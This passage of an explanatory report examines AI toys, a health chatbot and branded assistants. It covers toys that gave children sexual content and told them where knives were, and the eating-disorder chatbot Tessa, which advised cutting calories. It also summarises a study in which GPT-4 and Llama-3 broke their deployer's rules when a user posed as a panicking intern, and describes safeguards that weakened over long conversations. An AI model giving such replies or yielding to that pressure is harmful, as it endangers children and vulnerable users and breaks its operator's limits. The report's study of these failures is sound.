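PIRG then looked at how easily a toymaker could get access to a model. For a March 2026 report, its researchers applied for developer accounts at OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. The first four asked for little more than basic details such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the researchers planned to build and whether it was for minors.

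The researchers then built a chatbot imitating a talking teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each. *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* identifies the three as Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Anthropic's question did not stop them from building a mock toy, and a dishonest developer could give a false answer. The answers could still give Anthropic a list of customers making children's products to check more closely. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote both PIRG reports, said this was the least she would want if she ran an AI company.

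OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13 from their own chatbots, and Anthropic bars everyone under 18. These limits apply to people who open an account, but when a toymaker opens a developer account, the child using the toy never signs up. OpenAI told PIRG that no one under 13 may use any of its models, yet it allows several toymakers to build products for younger children. Its usage policies require those companies to "keep minors safe" and not expose them to unsuitable content.

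Google's rule is stricter and forbids developers from using its models in products meant for minors. Such a ban does little unless the provider looks for toys that break it, and PIRG found at least five toys whose sellers claimed to use Google's Gemini.

One reason to give toymakers the main responsibility is that they can ask for the child's age, write suitable instructions, filter replies and limit the length of conversations, while the model provider sees only the requests that reach its servers. OpenAI also offers developers tools for detecting harmful content and runs its own automated checks, but Murray and colleagues could not establish whether toymakers had to use those tools. Cross argued that it makes no sense for AI companies that have not released child-safe versions of their own chatbots to let anyone with a credit card build a children's product on the same technology.

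This disagreement depends partly on whether a narrow product can be safe when the general chatbot is not. In PIRG's tests, the toys Grok and Miko 3 refused most of the dangerous questions, so a toymaker's own restrictions can help a good deal. Miko 3 did worse in other tests.

### How often toys give unsuitable replies

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, tested Miko 3, Bondu and Curio's Grem, but not Kumma. Its researchers set up accounts with stated ages from 6 to 13, asked the toys prepared questions and played with them freely. They judged the replies against the organisation's own standards for each age. In Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), they rated 27% of the replies unsuitable for children, including some about drugs, self-harm and risky behaviour. Education Week's *'Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies'* (2026)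 reports that when a researcher posing as a child asked Miko 3 for a good place to jump from, the toy suggested a roof or a window and advised the user to be safe.

Some of the test questions were designed to find problems, so a child at home would not necessarily hear an unsuitable reply 27% of the time. Common Sense Media contrasts its result with a poll in which only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys reported that a toy had said something inappropriate, and argues that the true rate is much higher. But the two figures are not comparable, because the 4% is a share of parents and the 27% is a share of replies. The poll is also weak evidence that the toys are safe, since a third of those parents did not know whether their child's toy had said anything inappropriate.

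PIRG tested seven more chatbot toys for its November 2026 report. Two of them, a panda from GoLabs and a rabbit from Alilo, talked explicitly about sex and helped testers locate dangerous objects, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The panda listed ten places to look for knives. As with Kumma, the safeguards became less reliable as conversations went on. AI models had improved greatly in the year since the Kumma tests, but parents could still buy a toy with the same fault.

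That month, the BBC tested a plush toy for children aged three, and it answered a question about sex with a message for someone in a self-harm crisis (Stan, *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds*, 2026). Nobody could establish who made the toy. If it had harmed a child, the family would not have known which manufacturer to sue, and no one could have asked the manufacturer which model it had used.

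### Asking toymakers to name their models

In January 2026, 67 organisations and 42 individuals signed a letter to the heads of six toy companies, including FoloToy, Curio, Miko and Mattel. PIRG led the campaign with Fairplay, a group that opposes marketing to children. The signatories complained that toymakers disclosed too little about which models they used, how they tested their toys, what safeguards they had, and what happened to children's data. US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal had already asked the same companies about their safeguards. According to Fairplay's *100+ Experts and Organizations Urge Transparency from AI Toy Companies* (2026), the signatories wanted the companies to publish their answers to the senators and commit to more openness.

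The industry had responded to similar criticism two months earlier by stressing its attention to safety and privacy, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). The Toy Association, which represents about 850 American manufacturers, told PIRG that every toy sold in the United States must meet strict safety standards. This answer was limited because the mandatory standards that Murray and colleagues describe mainly concern hazards such as lead and choking, so a toy can meet them and still tell a child how to light a match.

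Naming the model might not have protected a child from Kumma. FoloToy was more open about its model than Curio or Miko, yet its bear gave the worst answers. A well-informed parent could have recognized GPT-4o as a model that also powered ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not allow children under 13 to use. But the parent could not have learned from the name that the bear's safeguards weakened during a long conversation.

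The name was more useful to PIRG and OpenAI, because PIRG could tell OpenAI that its model was in the bear, and OpenAI could suspend the toymaker. PIRG could not be certain which company to contact about Miko 3. The dispute over GPT-5.1 shows that a toymaker's disclosure is of little use if nobody can check it.

### California's pause on sales

California went beyond disclosure and temporarily banned making, selling or keeping in stock to sell any toy that includes a "companion chatbot". Governor Gavin Newsom signed the ban, Senate Bill 867, on 10 September 2026, as one of several child-safety bills described in Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards* (2026), and expires on 1 January 2031.

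The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), defines a toy as a physical item that a company designs, makes or markets for under-16s to play with. The first draft covered toys for children aged 12 or under, and a later version raised the limit to anyone under 18. The enacted text defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses in ordinary language and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. The definition excludes customer service bots, some video game characters and some voice assistants.

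Kumma would almost certainly fall under the ban. Leaving the age off the box would not help FoloToy, because it is enough that a toy is designed for children. Miko 3 is a harder case because, although it presented itself as a child's friend, it remembered so little that its maker could argue it did not sustain a relationship. Other toymakers might remove their toys' memory to make the same argument, which would also make the toys harder to steer into inappropriate responses.

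Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. Retailers had asked lawmakers to make them liable only if they knew a toy broke the law, but the final text contains no such condition and does not mention model providers. A company that only supplies a model probably does not count as making or selling a toy under the law, so any claim against it would depend on other law, such as the rules for component suppliers.

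A 2025 California law already required companies offering companion chatbots to tell users they knew to be minors that they were interacting with AI, and to repeat this every three hours. The companies also had to warn that such chatbots might not suit some minors. A label would not have solved the problem with Kumma, whose conversations the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026) quotes at length. A child who knows that the bear uses AI can still follow its directions to the knives. Paediatricians supporting the bill argued that young children may become attached to a chatbot without fully understanding that it is artificial, and the youngest cannot read a warning.

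Parents can read a label, though, and they usually buy the toys, so the case for a pause instead of a label also rests on the lack of agreed safety standards. A seller could accurately state that a toy used AI, but neither the seller nor the parent would have an accepted test of whether it was safe. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, said the pause would give regulators time to catch up. The Assembly's final vote was 74 to 1, according to Padilla's office, and the Senate passed the bill unanimously.

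Hinduja (2026), in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer*, argues that researchers know very little about how children use these toys, and that a ban would leave them knowing little more in 2031. Hinduja prefers public testing and cites the example of Kumma, which FoloToy withdrew after PIRG exposed it. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* similarly argues that the ban would only postpone the safety questions while foreign companies keep building the toys.

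Kumma only partly supports Hinduja's case. PIRG's test got quick results, but the bear returned to sale after about a week's review, and other toys failed similar tests a year later. The objection about research is stronger, because the law stops sales without funding studies or requiring an agency to write standards. The four years will be useful only if someone else does that work.

In October 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also announced the GUARD Act, a federal bill that would ban companion chatbots for minors. In March 2026 Senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand asked the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, to investigate whether Mattel and other companies were deceptively marketing unsuitable AI toys (Office of Senator Duckworth, *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children*, 2026). Mattel had announced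 a partnership with OpenAI in 2025. Such an investigation would not need a new law, but it would focus on what sellers told parents, and FoloToy had promised very little.

Some retailers have acted before the California ban begins. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed two of the toys PIRG had tested, according to toynews-online.biz. Ulanoff reports in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (2026) that in December 2026 Amazon was withdrawing many more AI toys and introducing safety checks for new ones.

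### What each party could have prevented

FoloToy could have prevented the most. A member of staff who talked to the bear for an hour and asked some awkward questions would probably have found the problem, and OpenAI had already warned publicly about long conversations. FoloToy could have cleared the bear's memory regularly or checked each reply before the speaker played it. It could also have offered only models that it had tested thoroughly with children in mind. Mattel's Hello Barbie, released in 2015, had a more restrictive design. It chose its replies from thousands of lines that writers had prepared, so it had no way of producing a new answer about sex or matches. (Mattel later withdrew the doll because of concerns about hacking and privacy, which a script does not solve.)

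OpenAI knew that its safeguards could weaken, and it allowed toymakers to use its models. It could have asked developers at sign-up whether they were making products for children, and required extra filters for those products. It also monitored activity on its service, but it announced Kumma's suspension only after PIRG's report. In its defence, OpenAI could not see the teddy bear, and a question about where to find knives looks ordinary if the user might be an adult.

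Hacker and Holweg's test with an unmodified copy of the model would divide the blame in a similar way. GPT-4o on its own could properly tell an adult where people keep knives, so FoloToy would be responsible for giving that answer to a child. Responsibility for the sexual conversations is harder to assign, because a weakness in the model may have contributed to them. OpenAI could point to its August statement as a warning of that weakness, though a general announcement may not be an adequate warning for a company making toys for young children.

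Parents could see that Kumma had no stated age range, could find the model's name in the menu, and could stay in the room while their child played. But they had no practical way of finding out what the bear might say after an hour. FoloToy sold Kumma from its own website, so there was no independent shop to test it first, and the mandatory American toy standards did not require anyone to check its conversations before sale.

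## Health tools that advise beyond their stated purpose

FoloToy knew which models Kumma used because it chose them. By contrast, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, says it did not know that its chatbot, Tessa, had started using generative AI, which composes new replies instead of picking them from a script.

Cass, a software company formerly called X2AI, developed Tessa with researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, according to VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023). They built the chatbot to deliver a course on body image and did not intend it for anyone in crisis. The version that the researchers studied used only a limited set of prewritten replies. One of the researchers, Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, told NPR (2023) that they chose this design because AI "isn't ready for this population".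 Their randomised trial assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder either to use the chatbot or to stay on a waiting list. After three and six months, the chatbot's users were somewhat less worried about their weight and shape.

In 2022 Cass added a feature that used generative AI to the eating-disorder chatbot Tessa. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, called it an "enhanced question and answer feature". The following spring, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) was preparing to close its 20-year-old telephone helpline while keeping Tessa. Tessa then told people to eat 1,000 fewer calories a day and measure their body fat with calipers, according to AusDoc's *Chatbot for patients with eating disorders shut down after delivering harmful advice*. Alexis Conason, a psychologist, said this could have worsened users' symptoms. NEDA took the chatbot offline.

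The weight-loss advice was outside the scope of a course on body image, even though it concerned food. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, said the experts who wrote the script would never have included such advice.

### What the charity knew about the upgrade

Thompson told NPR that Cass never informed NEDA of the changes and that NEDA would not have approved them. Rauws said that NEDA's contract covered them. Both could be right, since a contract can allow a supplier to upgrade its software without announcing each upgrade. But such a clause would not have made NEDA aware that Tessa could now write replies nobody had checked.

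Cass, the vendor, did not tell NEDA, the deployer, about the new feature, so NEDA could not tell users. NEDA also had no reason to doubt that the trial still applied, although the researchers had tested the scripted version. If Cass had told NEDA, the charity could have refused the feature or asked for a new trial. According to Futurism, Tessa's backers had stressed that it could not "go off the rails" like ChatGPT. That was a fair description of the scripted version, but the upgrade made it false.

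An injured user would probably have sued NEDA first, because NEDA offered the chatbot, Tessa, to the public. NEDA could then have tried to recover any damages from Cass, but its claim would have been weaker if the contract covered the upgrade. NEDA could also have discovered the problem itself by occasionally asking Tessa about dieting, which seems a modest precaution for a charity about to close its helpline.

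### When software counts as a medical device

Medical device law might have required someone to check Tessa before the upgrade reached users. Federal law in the United States defines a device partly by whether it is "intended for use" in diagnosing, curing, treating or preventing disease, and European law also defines devices partly by their purpose. Two identical programs can therefore have different legal status if their makers offer them for different purposes. A chatbot meant to prevent eating disorders arguably fits the American definition, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, chooses not to enforce device rules against many low-risk health apps.

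To determine a product's intended use, the FDA looks at the maker's labels and advertising, and can also consider the product's design and how the maker distributes it. Most general-purpose models escape device regulation because their providers say they are not for medical advice. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that such a statement should not exempt ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, because its intended use includes diagnosing symptoms and referring people for care. Their argument is stronger for a service with "Health" in its name than for a general assistant that also answers medical questions.

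In 2016 Congress exempted some software that helps health professionals make decisions. As the law firm Frier Levitt explains, the software must meet all four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
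4. It lets that professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The exemption depends on a trained person being able to notice a bad recommendation. Software that gives the same recommendation directly to a patient or caregiver is generally a device, according to the research-training organisation CITI Program. A product's status can therefore change if its maker offers the same model to patients instead of doctors.

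The FDA's 2022 guidance interpreted these criteria strictly. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought it added conditions not in the statute. On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced the guidance with the current version, which is more lenient towards software that gives a doctor a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA did not ask for public comment first. The FDA's commissioner presented the change as a way to promote AI innovation, though the guidance does not specifically mention AI.

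### Off-label use by doctors

A doctor may generally use an authorised device for a condition its label does not mention (off-label use), because the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine. The maker may not promote an off-label use, but it does not become responsible for that use merely by knowing that doctors do it. The doctor makes the decision and can face a malpractice claim if it was careless.

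A model can also give answers outside its FDA-authorised use. If a doctor asks a sepsis tool about a rash, this resembles ordinary off-label use, because the doctor has chosen to go beyond the label and can judge the answer. But nobody with medical training decided that users of Tessa, an eating-disorder chatbot, should receive dieting advice.

The comparison with off-label prescribing is imperfect even when a doctor asks the question. A drug prescribed off label is still the substance its maker tested for safety, but a model asked about a new subject produces new advice, and its maker may never have tested how well it handles that subject.

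### A test with five emergencies

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether written instructions could keep a general-purpose model within the exemption for decision support. They told the model that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office and that the FDA had not authorised it as a device. They said it could support health professionals but must not replace or direct their judgement, and warned that giving a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction would break the rules, especially in an emergency.

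The researchers gave this prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 in 2024. They used one scenario each from cardiology, family medicine, immunology, neurology and psychiatry. Each conversation began with a routine question about preventive care. The user then described an emergency (a cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, a stroke or an opioid overdose). Finally, the user claimed to be an intern who did not know what to do and pleaded for help. The researchers ran every scenario five times, so each model gave 25 replies to each request. They then repeated the test with 48 examples from the FDA's 2022 guidance added to the prompt.

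Both models' final answers on preventive care stayed within the rules. In a few conversations, Llama-3 began to give forbidden advice, then quickly replaced it with an apology. The models broke the rules far more often in the emergencies. The table shows how often they gave a specific diagnosis or treatment that would make the software a medical device.

| Request | Prompt | GPT-4 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
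| Emergency | Rules only | 100% | 52% |
| Emergency | Rules and 48 examples | 100% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | Rules only | 80% | 36% |
| Intern's plea | Rules and 48 examples | 68% | 76% |

The examples made no overall difference in the emergencies. The intern's plea was meant as a jailbreak, but GPT-4 broke the rules more often without it. Llama-3 broke them in 9 of 25 replies to the plea without the examples and in 19 of 25 with them. The sample is too small to explain the increase.

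Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, but the Llama-3 recommendations they list include aspirin for a severe allergic reaction, a stroke and an opioid overdose. Aspirin is not a standard first response to any of these, and it can be dangerous in a stroke caused by bleeding. Some of the advice may therefore have been worse than they judged.

Even a bystander could have used other answers, such as advice to call an ambulance, start CPR or give naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose. Someone could die if a product maker instructed its tool to withhold this advice to preserve the tool's legal status, and model providers may not want their models to obey such an instruction. Under Anthropic's constitution, for example, Claude should give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, whatever the product maker has told it. But the models also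 recommended inserting an intravenous line, which only a trained person can do safely.

The researchers acknowledge that they tested only two models and that other prompts might have worked better. Those models are now old, and newer ones follow careful instructions more reliably in ordinary conversation. The FDA has also relaxed the guidance the researchers used as their standard, so some of the replies might now qualify for the exemption. But a doctor treating a cardiac arrest still has little time to review the basis for a recommendation, so the fourth criterion would remain an obstacle.

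Weissman and colleagues want better ways to keep a model to its approved use. They also suggest that the FDA could authorise a model for general decision support instead of one specific use. This much broader label would cover answers that are now off-label, but Weissman and colleagues concede that nobody knows the best way to test such a product for safety and effectiveness.

### The FDA's plans for general-purpose models

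In November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed mental-health devices that use generative AI. The FDA had not authorised any at the time. The panel considered a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with depression, and then how the risks would change if people could buy it without a prescription or children used it. The panel only gives advice, so the meeting created no new requirements for products like Tessa.

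The FDA published a broader discussion paper on generative AI devices in August 2026. According to Covington (2026), the paper measures risk by how strongly a tool directs its user towards an action and by what could happen if its output is wrong. Many of the emergency answers in Weissman and colleagues' test would score highly on both. The FDA accepted comments until 19 October and received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. The discussion paper has no legal force, and the FDA has not yet turned it into rules.

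The paper also proposes letting model providers voluntarily send the FDA confidential files about their models. Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc, a lawyer, compares this to an existing practice for drugs in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026). A company that makes gel capsules may want to keep its recipe secret from the drug company that buys them, but the FDA needs to know what is in the capsule. Such files would help the FDA assess a device, but hospitals and patients would learn nothing about the model from them. A provider with an unflattering test result could also choose not to file.

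In July 2025 the FDA wrote that it would "explore methods to identify and tag" devices on its public list that use foundation models, a term that covers general-purpose models. Hospitals would learn more from these tags, but the FDA does not appear to have begun adding them. The list had grown to about 1,600 AI devices by September 2026, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026).

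A hospital could learn from a tag that a device might have latent capabilities, but not what they are. Some devices could also go untagged, because the FDA finds devices for its list mainly by looking for AI-related terms in their public summaries and classifications, and it can miss a device whose maker uses other words. Many health tools would never receive a tag because they are not devices.

### Source attributes in health records

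A separate federal rule covers some tools that the FDA does not review. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies software for electronic health records. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

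Since January 2025, certified software that comes with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to provide 31 "source attributes", or facts about the tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it performs, its intended use, and when its developer advises against using it. Developers must also manage the tool's risks.

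The rule applies to any tool that learns from training data and produces a prediction, recommendation or similar output. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) notes that this definition does not depend on risk or intended use. A developer therefore cannot avoid the rule by adding a disclaimer, though that might work under device law. But the rule covers only tools that the developer supplies with its certified software. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) requires access for "a limited set of identified users", which need not include patients. For some attributes, the software may state that the information is unavailable.

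In December 2025 ONC proposed to drop the source attributes in a plan to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the final rule of October 2026 removes only 14 criteria but still drops the source attributes and the risk-management duty. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, so the old requirements apply until then.

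ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the descriptions during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also said that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. Most commenters on the proposal opposed the cut. Some replied that the descriptions were mainly for the hospital staff who buy tools and check their safety, so it mattered little whether doctors opened them. That reply is persuasive because a hospital needs the information before it installs a tool. ONC's point about the FDA is weaker, since many of these tools fall outside the FDA's device review.

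To be exempt from device law, developers must still let doctors review the basis for each recommendation. This keeps some transparency, but it does not require them to tell a hospital who paid for the tool or how they tested it.

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to demand the 31 attributes in their purchase contracts, and again whenever the vendor updates the model. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small clinic may have to accept the vendor's standard terms. The same clause would have helped NEDA, because Cass would have had to describe Tessa's new feature before users found it.

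## Branded assistants that do not say which model they run on

NEDA could have asked its supplier what had changed in Tessa, but someone who opens a company's chat window can usually ask only the chatbot. *The secret ingredients powering AI chatbots* (Capelouto, 2026), written for the news site Semafor, describes dozens of conversations with companies' chatbots. Almost all the chatbots refused to name their model, however Capelouto phrased the question.

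The assistant on the travel site Kayak said that "the fine folks at Kayak" had made it with help from "some AI wizards". A Kayak spokesperson later told a journalist that it ran on OpenAI's technology. The hotel company Hilton told the journalist that its AI Planner used Claude Sonnet, from Anthropic. Customers could not easily get this information from either chatbot.

Capelouto also asked the chatbots political questions, in case evasive answers pointed to a Chinese model. Hilton's assistant often declined or cut its answer short, especially on China, yet it ran on an American model. Kayak's assistant joked that it was there "to help you travel, not to start an international incident", then gave a measured answer about Taiwan. Hilton's restrictions were probably ordinary content moderation, so a customer who guessed the model from such replies could easily be wrong. Capelouto does not list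 the chatbots or count the refusals, so the test does not give a refusal rate.

Pinterest was more open with its investors. Its chief executive, Bill Ready, told them on a call in August 2026 that open-source models cost the company less than 8% of what comparable closed ones would. Capelouto attributes part of the saving to Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Pinterest fine-tuned Qwen on its own data and uses it for shopping assistants and chatbots. It is unclear from the article whether Ready named Qwen on the call.

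An American company whose assistant runs on a Chinese model may have a commercial reason not to disclose it. In a June 2026 survey by the research firm Public First, 9% of American respondents said they trusted Chinese models, and 52% said they trusted American ones. The survey measured trust in general, so some respondents might not mind if a Chinese model helped them choose a lipstick.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI let a product conceal

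Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules allow an assistant to withhold the name of the model it runs on. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude may decline to reveal which model a product runs on, but it should not deny being Claude or imply that it is a different model. If a guest asks Hilton's assistant whether it is Claude, the assistant may decline to answer, but it should not say no.

OpenAI's Model Spec leads to much the same result through a more general rule, that the model should protect a maker's confidential information without lying about it. For example, it can decline to discuss hidden instructions but should not deny having them if a user asks directly. A user can waive the rule against lying, as in a game, but a product maker cannot. By the same reasoning, Kayak's assistant could keep OpenAI's name secret but should not claim to run on Google's Gemini. The reply about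 "AI wizards" avoided the question without saying anything clearly false.

These rules prevent some lies, but they do not require a company to publish the model's name. They also depend on training, which does not always work, and a maker's software could alter a reply before the user sees it. Even a direct answer can be wrong, because a model can give its name only if its training or system prompt supplied it.

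### Cursor's model and the Kimi licence

In March 2026, the American company Anysphere launched a model called Composer 2 for its coding tool, Cursor. The company promised "frontier-level coding intelligence" in its announcement but did not mention that it had started from another company's model, according to VentureBeat. Within hours, a developer known as Fynn used a program to view Cursor's internet traffic and found a model identifier that included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards successful results. Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for its previous model and quickly blocked it again.

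Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, confirmed the connection the same day and said that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, said leaving Kimi out of the announcement had been a mistake, and Cursor promised to name the base model next time.

Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as Composer 2's base model. The team chose it after testing possible base models on coding knowledge and on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, among other things. The team then trained it further on a large dataset, mostly code, and used reinforcement learning on tasks that imitated real Cursor sessions. Composer 2.5, released in May, used the same base, according to Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026).

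Moonshot employees found that Composer 2 split text into pieces exactly as Kimi does, and publicly asked whether Cursor had paid and was following the licence, according to BestHub's *Is Cursor’s Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* Moonshot then posted that it was proud to see Kimi used as the foundation for Composer 2. It confirmed that Cursor had access through an authorised commercial arrangement with Fireworks AI, which hosts models.

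The Kimi licence allows commercial use, but a large product must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5". Digital Applied gives the threshold as 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Cursor's developer, Anysphere, announced in November 2025 that its annualised revenue exceeded $1 billion, which is more than $80 million a month. BestHub also concludes that Cursor passed the threshold, but it relies on the company's $29.3 billion valuation, which is not a measure of revenue. Under the standard licence, Cursor should therefore have shown the name. The arrangement with Fireworks might have changed that requirement. Moonshot said the use was authorised, but this does not establish whether the requirement still applied.

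The licence is stricter on large products than Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules are, because the product must show the model's name even if no user asks. But the requirement is meant to credit Moonshot, which can waive it, and a Cursor customer who wanted to know the model's name would probably have had no right to enforce it.

### The House report on Chinese models

In April 2026, two committees of the House of Representatives began investigating American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published the resulting report on 20 November with the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Both chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, are Republicans.

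US lawmakers examined three companies. The short-term rental company Airbnb used customised versions of Qwen, one of them in an assistant that handled about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Another version summarised about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. The lawmakers noted that the third company's use of a Chinese model, Anysphere's use of Kimi, became public only because an outside developer found it.

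The chairmen reached five main findings, which Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises:

1. American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but the use is hard to track because anyone can download a model without dealing with its developer. Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models.
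2. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. In the latest ranking the committees reviewed, the top American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.
3. Much of the Chinese developers' progress depends on training their models on the output of American ones.
4. The Chinese government supports the free release of models as a way to make other countries dependent on them.
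5. The risks are growing, and ordinary tests may miss some of them. For example, researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects.

The 41% figure does not measure what share of American products runs on Chinese models, since people also download models for research or out of curiosity, and one download can serve millions of customers. The case studies are firmer evidence because the companies supplied documents and briefed the committees' staff. But the chairmen chose only three companies, so the case studies cannot show how common the practice is.

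The report's 12 recommendations include developing American open-weight models and testing Chinese ones systematically. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials", a list that would help buyers identify the models behind a product. The list would mainly help organisations that buy software, and an Airbnb guest would benefit only if Airbnb published it or acted on it.

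Three people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House science office were considering making companies disclose on their websites any use of Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). This would reach the public more directly, but it was unclear in November whether the idea had much support. Moolenaar welcomed it. Airbnb replied that its AI ran "overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it used the few Chinese ones only through approved American service providers.

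Such a rule would apply to Airbnb but not to Kayak or Hilton, whose chatbots also avoided naming their models. It would also be a deterrent, since the officials hoped publicity would discourage companies from using Chinese models. According to Capelouto, executives say pressure from Washington has not stopped companies from using these models but may make some less willing to admit it. If so, a voluntary disclosure system would be least effective for Chinese models, which are Congress's main concern.

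### Presto Automation and the duty to investors

One American company has faced legal action for obscuring whose AI it used. Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. According to *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), all the units in commercial use from November 2021 to September 2022 ran on another company's speech recognition. Presto nevertheless called it "our technology". One press release mentioned the supplier, Hi Auto, as a partner, but the SEC found that this did not tell investors how much Presto relied on it.

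Presto then introduced its own system and claimed it eliminated human order-taking. But workers in places such as the Philippines and India entered every order in the original version and about 70% of orders in a later one. Presto accepted a cease-and-desist order without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2025) imposed no civil penalty, citing the company's cooperation and corrections.

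The main provision, Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, prohibits obtaining money from the sale of securities by misstating an important fact or omitting one needed to keep other statements from misleading. Carelessness is enough to break this rule. A fact is important if a reasonable investor would have cared about it, and investors had reason to care about Hi Auto. Staff at an investment bank asked Presto whether it could keep serving its largest restaurant customer if Hi Auto, its supplier, left.

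A driver ordering a burger is not buying securities, so this provision gives the driver no claim. The driver also has different interests from an investor, such as getting the right order, and might not care who owned the speech recognition. Presto also described a supplier's technology as its own, and a company does not make that claim if its chatbot merely refuses to name its model. If a company falsely told customers that it had built its model, they would have to rely on consumer protection law, which generally requires that the claim was likely to affect their decisions.

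Pinterest similarly told its investors about open-source models because the savings from them affect profits. Shoppers can read what a listed company tells its investors, but few would think to look there for information about a chatbot.

### Arguments for and against naming the model

Capelouto thinks companies should disclose what powers their chatbots, especially when a user asks. Capelouto argues that food labels should list ingredients even though many people ignore them, and that the same reasoning applies to chatbots.

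A model's name alone is a poor guide to where users' words go, although one argument for naming the model is that users should know this. *Tracking Conversations* (2026), a study of privacy in AI chatbots, explains that services offering several companies' models may forward a user's question to the model's developer or process it on their own systems. Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States, and the House committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending data directly to China. By contrast, a shop that uses an American model through its developer's online service sends customers' words to another company. Someone worried about privacy would learn more from a list of the companies that receive the conversation.

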